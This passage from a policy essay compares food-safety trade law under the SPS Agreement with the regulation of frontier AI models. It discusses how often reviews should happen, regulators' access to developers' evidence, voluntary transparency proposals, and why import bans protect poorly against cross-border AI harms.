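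The E171 that toxicologists assessed in 2021 was much the same substance that the 2017 rat study had tested, so the older results were still relevant. An AI developer, however, may replace a model within months, or give it new tools without retraining it. Few people may still be using the model by the time a two-year study of it is finished.

Reviews every four years are therefore too slow for restrictions on particular models. Shorter intervals would help, but it would be better to require a review after certain events, such as a serious incident, a much more capable model or a new test that works. Article 5.7 could allow this, because what counts as a reasonable period depends on the circumstances. Frequent reviews also require staff. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus says the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent experts, though these posts are difficult to fund.

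Faster reviews would not help if regulators could not see the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, describes an unusually open investigation of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry when the danger being studied is the speed of AI development, but the removals mean that outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

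Food regulators face a milder version of this problem. The United States and Canada refused to hand over their confidential studies of the hormone MGA, but European scientists could have obtained MGA and run their own studies. Nobody outside an AI company can test its unreleased models without its permission.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. This would be a real improvement, but the arrangement is voluntary and the company could end it whenever it wanted.

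For AI, a government's duty to "seek" information would have to come with the power to obtain it. Otherwise officials could satisfy the duty by asking a developer for data, even if the developer refused. The AI Act gives the Commission such powers over models on the EU market. A law could go further and let the government keep a restriction in place while a developer withholds the relevant data, as long as officials protect the developer's trade secrets.

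### Harm that an import ban cannot stop

Under the SPS Agreement, each country decides how much risk to accept, largely because its own consumers, animals and plants bear the risk from what it imports. If the EU bans hormone-treated beef, people eating there avoid the residues even if the United States allows it. Pests and diseases can also cross borders in other ways, but controls on imported fruit or fish block one route.

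A ban on importing an AI model may offer much less protection than a ban on importing food. Suppose a government bans a foreign model because of the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software. Its hospitals can no longer use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses, but a criminal abroad can still use it to attack them, so the ban restricts trade and may make the hospitals less safe. For other harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, an import ban works about as well as it does for food.

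A government threatened by cyberattacks has an obvious interest in protecting its own territory, but it cannot do so by controlling what its residents buy. The EU's residue limits to protect bees raise a different difficulty, because the EU must explain why it has an interest in insects in Brazil.

The freedom to choose a level of protection is also harder to defend when the danger crosses borders, because a country that lets its developers take large risks exposes people elsewhere who never agreed to them. WTO law does not deal with this, because it limits how strict an importing country can be, not how lax an exporting country can be. Governments would need an agreement on what developers may build and test, with inspectors who have access to the companies. OpenAI recognises part of the problem in its call for shared limits, arguing that common rules would keep cautious developers from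 being left behind. But a promise among companies does not bind a developer that refuses to join.
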